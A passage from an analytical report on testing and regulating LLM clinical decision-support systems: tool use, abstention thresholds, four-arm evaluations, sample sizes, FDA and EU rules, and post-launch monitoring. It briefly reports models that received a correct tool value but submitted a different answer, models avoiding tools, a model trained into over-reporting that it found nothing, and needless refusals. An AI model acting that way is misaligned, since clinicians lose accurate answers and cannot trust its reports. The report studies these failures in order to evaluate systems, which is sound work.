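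A wrong program is also a risk because it repeats its mistake for every patient affected. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that eight random examples may never test a rarely used part of a rule. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) reports more than 20 errors in the original benchmark's calculators, which human researchers had published.

His results also suggest that much of the gain comes from giving the model the rule, whether the model or a program does the arithmetic. Adding the calculator's specification to the prompt, without any program, raised two GLM models' accuracy from about 52% to between 81% and 85%. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning reached 95% to 97%, and he attributes most of its remaining errors to the benchmark itself. For a leading model, a program's main benefits may be that it gives the same result every time and that a hospital can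 inspect it.

The system should run the calculator automatically instead of leaving the choice to the model. *Medmarks* (2026) gave models optional tools for the same kind of question, and the effects ranged from large gains to large losses. Some models called a tool, received the correct value and submitted a different one. Strong models such as Gemini 3 Pro often seemed too confident that they did not need the tools.

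Realistic requests are harder still, because the user doesn't say which calculator to use. In *MedMCP-Calc* (2026), models had to work out from a vague description what to calculate and then find the values in a patient database. Claude Opus 4.5 got 33.9% of the calculations right, and one problem was again that models avoided the tools.

### Waiting for better models

The radiology study makes it possible to follow successive OpenAI models on the same questions with the same evidence:

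| Model | Right from memory (of 104) | Wrong despite relevant evidence (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59 | 14 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 79 | 9 |
| o3 | 89 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 85 | 3 |

Errors fell by 79% between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5, from 14 to 3. But the newer models could also answer far more of the questions correctly without the evidence, so they may not have become much better at using it.

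The improvement was also less clear on a second set of 65 exam questions, 48 of which had relevant evidence. GPT-4 Turbo and o3 each got about six of the 65 questions (9%) wrong despite relevant evidence. In Wang and Chen's test with Cochrane abstracts, GPT-5 did only slightly better than GPT-4o-mini, though mistakes in the answer key may have left little room for improvement.

Newer models have improved most clearly at ignoring irrelevant pages, as in *VELD-QA*, and less at applying rules that the prompt does not state.

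### Declining to answer

All of these methods leave some errors, so a system may also need to answer fewer questions. In the invented example from the first section, 70% of questions had sufficient evidence, and the model answered 85% of those correctly and 40% of the rest. If it declined whenever the evidence was insufficient, 100 questions would turn out like this:

| | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
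|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 71.5 | 28.5 | 0 |
| Declines if evidence is insufficient | 59.5 | 10.5 | 30 |

By abstaining when the evidence is insufficient, the system avoids 18 wrong answers but also loses 12 right ones. The remaining 10.5 wrong answers are all reasoning errors, which this kind of abstention cannot prevent. In practice, the system would also misjudge whether some of the evidence was sufficient.

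To avoid reasoning errors, the system has to estimate whether its answer is correct, as GLEAN does. Zhang and colleagues tested GLEAN on a set of diagnoses, half of which were wrong. With Qwen3-30B, about 11% were wrong in the half that GLEAN rated highest. Out of 200 diagnoses, a system that released only that half to doctors would withhold about 89 of the 100 wrong ones, but also about 11 of the 100 right ones.

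The same rule gave very different results for each disease. In the top half, 4% of diverticulitis diagnoses were wrong, compared with 28% for pancreatitis. A hospital should therefore choose its threshold by the risk of error, not by the share of questions it wants answered. If a wrong answer does *W* units of harm and no answer does *U*, the system should answer only when:

probability of error < *U* / *W*

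If a wrong answer is ten times as harmful as no answer, the system should decline whenever the chance of error is 10% or more. For the man on apixaban, a wrong "no" is far more harmful than no answer, because without an answer the doctor only has to check the chart. The system should therefore decline his case even when the chance of error is very small.

This works only if the probabilities are accurate. In GLEAN, fitting the scores to labeled cases reduced the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy from 22 percentage points to 4. The fitting barely changed which diagnoses scored highest, so a system can rank its answers well and still badly misestimate how often they are correct.

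Rewarding abstention in training can also make a model report too often that it found nothing, as the small model trained by Knorr and colleagues did at first.

Some systems are designed to withhold unsupported answers. DoAtlas-1 (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stores 1,445 treatment and risk effects from 754 studies as structured data. Each entry specifies the population, comparison, outcome, time span and type of measure. If the stored evidence cannot answer a query, the system returns no number, only a flag that identifies the problem. It could run 80.5% of queries, but that figure does not measure how many of the results were correct.

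A flag that identifies the missing fact is more useful to a doctor than a plain refusal. In the metformin case, the system could report the eGFR of 38 and the rules for starting and continuing the drug, then explain that the medication list and the spring note conflict on whether the patient still takes it. The doctor would then know to ask her.

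## What should be tested and required before clinical use?

Even the best of these methods leaves some errors, so a hospital needs to know how often and how badly a system will fail with its own documents and patients. Published scores for the underlying model don't measure this. Testing has to cover the whole system: the model, its instructions, the search engine and the records it searches.

### A test with four arms

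An evaluator can ask the same question about the same patient under four conditions, or arms, and change only the evidence. For the woman with an eGFR of 38, the question is whether to start metformin:

| Arm | What the system works from | Good answer | What a wrong answer points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied evidence | The current label, her latest eGFR and a complete medication history, all chosen by experts | Advise against starting it | A reasoning error |
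| Own search | The hospital's documents and her whole record | Advise against starting it | A retrieval or reasoning error |
| Conflicting evidence | An active metformin order and a note that she stopped taking it | Report the conflict and suggest asking her | The system missed one source or picked a side without good reason |
| Missing evidence | The same record without any eGFR | Ask for a recent eGFR | The system guessed |

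When the evaluator supplies the evidence, search cannot cause errors, so any that remain come from the model or a faulty answer key. Clinicians should check both the key and the evidence beforehand. If accuracy is 92% with supplied evidence and 80% with the system's own search, searching lowers accuracy by about 12 percentage points. That drop includes errors caused by distracting passages as well as missed ones, so the evaluator should also save the search results and check whether they contained sufficient evidence.

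The conflict arm tests whether the system can weigh sources against each other. It needs some cases in which the order is right, some in which the note is right, and some that can be resolved only by asking the patient. Otherwise a system could pass by always following the note.

A system that always declined to answer would get a perfect score when evidence is missing and zero when it is supplied. Evaluators can also test directly for needless refusals. Gumus marked ten harmless but sensitive questions for this purpose, on subjects such as emergency contraception and medical cannabis.

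Averaging the four results would hide most of what the test found. These two invented systems have the same average:

| System | Supplied evidence | Own search | Conflicting evidence | Missing evidence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 88% | 46% | 50% | 70% |
| B | 80% | 72% | 62% | 66% | 70% |

The average weights each arm equally, but no clinic's questions will be split that way. If 90% of real questions resemble the own-search arm and 5% resemble each of the last two, system A will be right 84% of the time and system B 71%. But A is also more likely to mislead a doctor when the chart is incomplete.

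Errors also differ in how much harm they could do. An evaluator can have clinicians sort them by severity and give each level a weight:

expected harm = sum of (number of errors at each level × weight of that level)

Suppose a minor error counts as 1 and a serious one as 50. A system with 20 minor errors and 1 serious one per 1,000 answers scores 70. Another with 40 minor errors and no serious ones scores 40, so it is safer despite making almost twice as many mistakes. The weights are a matter of judgment, so the evaluator should publish the raw counts with them. Gumus deducted six points from any answer that cited a fabricated source or one the agent had not retrieved, more than the five points awarded for getting both the direction and the size of the effect right, but others might deduct fewer.

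### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a system makes no serious errors in 300 independent cases. Its true error rate could still be about 1%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 cases is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a test finds no serious errors, the 95% upper limit on the true error rate is about 3 divided by the number of cases. A system that made no serious errors in 300 cases could therefore still have an error rate of up to about 1%, or up to about 200 serious errors a year at a hospital that asked it 20,000 questions. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 cases without a serious error.

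The 300 cases also have to be in the same arm. Dividing them equally among four arms leaves 75 in each, and finding no errors in 75 cases is compatible with an error rate of almost 4%.

The test cases must be independent. Ten questions about each of 30 patients are not 300 independent cases, because one misread chart can make all ten answers wrong, and repeating a question doesn't add a patient. If reviewers notice only 80% of serious errors, the upper limit on their rate rises from 1% to about 1.2%. The calculation applies only to patients like those in the test.

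### What evaluations usually leave out

Few published evaluations come close to this. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) is a review of 157 studies of RAG in health care, from searches up to May 2026:

| What the studies reported | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Offline testing only, outside clinical work | 89.2% |
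| Human evaluation of the output | 59.9% |
| A separate test of retrieval | 29.9% |
| A formal safety evaluation | 28.7% |
| Whether the answer was grounded in or faithful to the evidence | 26.1% |
| A fine-grained check of the answer against its evidence | 14.0% |

Unless a study tests retrieval separately, it cannot show whether a better search engine or a better model would help more. Only 26 of the 94 studies that used human ratings reported how well the raters agreed, which makes those ratings hard to trust. Of the 41 studies that used an LLM judge, only 15 reported trying to control its bias. Zhao and colleagues found little testing of how systems handle contradictions in settings close to real care.

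These figures cover only what researchers reported, and some may have run checks that they left out of their papers. An early prototype also does not need a hospital trial, and only 44.6% of the RAG studies in the review concerned clinical decision support. Still, a hospital that relies on the published literature will usually learn how often a system answered stored questions correctly, but little about why it failed or what harm its errors could cause.

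### When the model changes

The published result may also concern a model that is no longer sold. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies of generative AI that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. When the studies appeared, the newest model in each had a median age of 281 days (395 days for journal articles and 56 days for preprints). In 35 of the 40, at least one tested model family already had a public successor, and only three had clearly repeated any of their tests with a newer model.

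Iacono chose the studies for variety and coded them alone, so the percentages don't describe the whole field. Many of the studies were not about medicine, but the delay is plausible for clinical research, which often needs ethical approval and expert raters.

An old result can be too pessimistic, because newer models usually do better, but it can also be too reassuring. Suppose an update corrects 40 errors on a set of 1,000 test questions and introduces 15 new ones. Accuracy rises by 2.5 points, but the system now gives wrong advice on 15 questions it used to answer correctly, and doctors may have learned to trust it on those. The hospital's 300 cases without a serious error were run on the old version, so it has to run them again on the new one and compare the answers case by case.

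A hospital may not notice when a model changes. Only seven of the 40 studies identified the exact version of a model they tested, and one product name can cover several versions. Iacono cites Claude Fable 5, for which Anthropic reported that requests that triggered its safeguards could go to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Changing the prompt, the search engine or the document collection can also alter the answers. Test reports should therefore record the exact model, its settings, the retrieval setup and the dates.

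Iacono points out that some findings last longer than others. A model's accuracy score can be out of date within months. Evidence on how doctors respond to a convincing citation may hold for years, although it too depends partly on what the model writes.

### Which systems does FDA regulate?

In the United States, the legal requirements depend first on whether software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support from the definition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing in March, lists four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

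1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or signals or patterns from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyze or print medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
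4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it when she makes a decision about a patient.

The conditions concern what the software takes in and what its maker intends. None of them sets a maximum error rate.

FDA's guidance from January 2026, which is not legally binding, explains how the agency applies the conditions. According to *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript by the consultancy Innolitics, software can fall outside the definition of a device if it recommends how to use a drug in line with the current label. Software that advises doctors on metformin could therefore fall outside device regulation if the doctors can review the basis for its advice. A version for patients would be a device, and so would software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke.

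FDA also relaxed its position on software that gives a single recommendation. It still considers a specific treatment instruction to fail the third condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use.

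This policy is easiest to apply to a program with one narrow task. A language model that answers open questions may present only one treatment when several are reasonable, and its developer cannot list in advance the patients for whom that will happen.

The second condition may also be hard for language models to meet. The FDA counts information as suitable if someone has independently verified that it is accurate, reliable and not missing anything important. Guidelines and drug labels qualify, but even when a model cites a label, it can also draw on what it learned in training, and nobody has verified all of that.

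### Can the doctor review the basis?

To meet the fourth condition, FDA recommends that developers describe the software's purpose, the data it needs, how they built it, and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. Sources should be identifiable, for example by a guideline's date or version. An FDA official, asked how the condition applies to language models, replied that such software may meet it if it sufficiently enables independent review. FDA has no specific recommendations on what usability tests would show that it does.

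The condition assumes that the doctor has time to review. The FDA accepts that she may not have it in an emergency, so it treats software for urgent decisions as a device. The agency warns that automation bias can lead a clinician to follow bad advice or to miss something because no alert appeared. But a doctor with a full waiting room may also have little time to review, even when the decision is not urgent.

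It also assumes that reviewing the stated basis for an answer exposes errors, but in the CORA study, a citation that seemed to support a wrong answer often persuaded physicians to adopt that answer. The model may not even have based its answer on the passage it cited.

Missing information is a harder problem. The FDA wants recommendations to rest on inputs "that do not omit material information" and wants the software to point out gaps. A system can report that a record has no eGFR, but it can't report that its search missed a note.

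A developer could test directly whether clinicians catch wrong answers when they review them, since listing sources on the screen does not establish that they do. Clinicians would receive a mix of right and wrong answers with the usual citations and time limit, and the developer would count how many wrong answers they rejected. Some of the wrong answers should rest on outdated guidelines or incomplete records.

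### FDA's plans for generative AI

In August 2026, FDA asked for comments on how it should evaluate devices that use generative AI. FDA states that its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper creates no new obligations for developers.

The central idea is to assess these devices somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, with exams, then supervised practice, then continued checks. One reason is that testing a representative sample of inputs is impractical for a device that accepts any question. The FDA would evaluate the finished product as hospitals will use it, not the model alone.

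Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes ten abilities for the exam stage, including recognizing emergencies, staying within the intended use, adjusting doses for kidney function and converting units. False confidence about outdated information would count as a safety failure. The list does not include a separate comparison of how the system performs with supplied evidence and with evidence it finds itself, so a device could fail without anyone learning whether to repair its search or its use of evidence.

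The next stage would use one or more of five methods:

- running the device on past patients' data
- "shadow deployment", in which the device handles real cases but its output does not reach the people providing care
- conversations with trained actors
- having clinicians judge the device's output on real cases
- a prospective study, sometimes with randomization

Shadow deployment would suit the four-arm test well, because it supplies real questions from the hospital's own records without exposing patients to the answers.

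The FDA also has to decide what to compare a device with. For questions without a single right answer, it suggests the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. These are very different standards. A device could match the median clinician and still do worse than half the doctors who use it.

Many regulatory requirements remain undecided. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that FDA has not explained which generative functions count as devices or how much evidence each level of risk would require. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) adds that FDA does not discuss how developers should set requirements for a device with such varied output. According to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, FDA received more than 500 comments,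 and formal guidance could be months or years away.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act is a general law that regulates AI systems according to their risk. It already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. The Parliament approved changes to the Act in June 2026. Its press release, *AI Act* (2026), describes them as simplifications that keep the law's main provisions and risk-based approach.

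The changes postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including risk management and human oversight. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives December 2, 2027 as the new deadline for stand-alone systems on the Act's high-risk list and August 2028 as the other new deadline. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system has applied since August 2, 2026.

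Clinical software also falls under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. As adopted in 2017, that regulation has no exemption like the American one for software whose basis a doctor can review. It requires an outside body to assess software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The original AI Act also classified such software as high-risk AI. *IA : que prévoit l'accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?* (Wery, 2026) lists the removal of double regulation among the changes that negotiators agreed in May, so developers should check the amended text to see which duties still apply on top of the device rules.

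### Matching the evidence to the use

The amount of testing should depend on what the system does and how easily someone can catch its errors:

| Use | Example | Main danger | Evidence to require first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a passage | Show the label's section on kidney function | An outdated or irrelevant passage | Tests of retrieval, with the source's date on the screen |
| Summarizing a record | List current drugs and recent results | An omission that nobody notices | Comparison of summaries with full records |
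| Recommending treatment | Advise whether to start metformin | A convincing wrong answer | All four arms, then a study with clinicians |
| Acting without review | Cancel an order for apixaban | Harm before anyone sees the error | Prospective trials, strict limits on what it can do, and a way to undo it |

FDA's discussion paper has a similar scale, from giving information to acting alone, but combines it with a second scale for the consequences of a wrong output. According to Innolitics, FDA puts advice on adjusting a patient's basal insulin near the top of the second scale, even though the advice only gives information. It rates automatically prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat as less risky than automatically starting orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke.

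Summaries probably deserve more caution than their place on such a scale suggests. The FDA gives patient summaries as an example of software that can fall outside the definition of a medical device, but an omission from a summary is much harder to notice than an irrelevant passage. For the man on apixaban, a summary that left out the March 10 note could be as dangerous as bad advice about the lumbar puncture.

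### Wider use now, or wait?

The best argument for wider use now is that errors are already common in care without these systems. In the Kenyan clinics, reviewers found diagnostic errors in about a third of visits without AI Consult. At the lower rate found with the tool, a clinic with 10,000 visits a year would have about 600 fewer visits with a diagnostic error. If the benefit is real, waiting a year would let those errors happen, though nobody would report them as harm from the delay. The gain may be greatest where specialists are scarce.

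The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) makes the related argument that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber's members include device makers and model developers, who would profit from faster approval, but this interest does not make the argument wrong.

The case for waiting starts with the later trial in the same clinics, which did not establish that fewer patients had treatment failures. Better ratings for the notes may therefore not mean better health. A faulty system can also repeat one mistake across every hospital that uses it, while a doctor's mistakes affect only her own patients. Once staff depend on a system, it is difficult to withdraw. And a result from one network of clinics, where managers fixed delays and coached staff, may not carry over to a hospital that installs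 the software without taking those steps.

People also disagree about who should bear the risk. Provider groups have asked the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That is true for evaluating the model itself, but only the hospital can test it on the hospital's records.

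A hospital can decide separately on each use of a language model. It can reasonably start now with using the model to find passages, with the source and date visible. Treatment advice can first run in shadow mode, where clinicians don't see the output, and then be shown to clinicians in a few departments while others continue as before for comparison. Nothing in the evidence so far supports letting a language model change treatment without review.

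### Monitoring after launch

FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterward. Innolitics, which advises device makers, favors this because testing before launch is expensive and covers only one version of a product. The argument has some merit, since no test can anticipate every question. But monitoring detects many errors only after patients have been exposed to them, so it is a poor substitute for testing wherever a single error could kill. Lenz observes that FDA has been reluctant to make this trade for other devices.

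Monitoring depends on logs. For each answer, the system should save the question, the passages and patient data in the context, the date of each source, the exact model version, the answer and what the clinician did next. Without the context, nobody can later tell a retrieval error from a reasoning error. The log should hold a copy of the patient data rather than a link to the record, because someone may later correct the medication list. Because the logs contain patient data, they need the same protection as the patient record.

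*Auditing.* Clinicians can report only the errors they notice, and they miss most omissions. Independent reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of answers against the full record. The sample must be fairly large. If 0.5% of answers contain a serious error, a random sample of 100 has only a 39% chance of including one, and a sample of about 600 is needed to raise that chance to 95%. Reviewers can check additional answers about high-risk drugs or conflicting records, but they should report those results separately, because including them would distort the overall error rate.

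The FDA asks whether software could do some of this supervision. An automated judge can evaluate every answer, but it may miss the same errors as the system it checks, so clinicians still need to review some of the answers it passes.

Repeating a fixed set of test questions every night would help reveal an unannounced change to the model, but not a change in medicine. If the FDA lowered metformin's cut-off tomorrow, an outdated system would keep passing until someone updated the answer key.

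Hospitals need a simple way for staff to report wrong answers, including those they caught in time, and someone with the authority to switch the system off. Hospitals should send these reports to the developer with the logged evidence, because the same fault may affect other hospitals. US device makers must report to the FDA any deaths and serious injuries linked to their products. That duty does not cover decision support that falls outside the definition of a device, so hospitals should require incident reporting and advance notice of model updates in their contracts.
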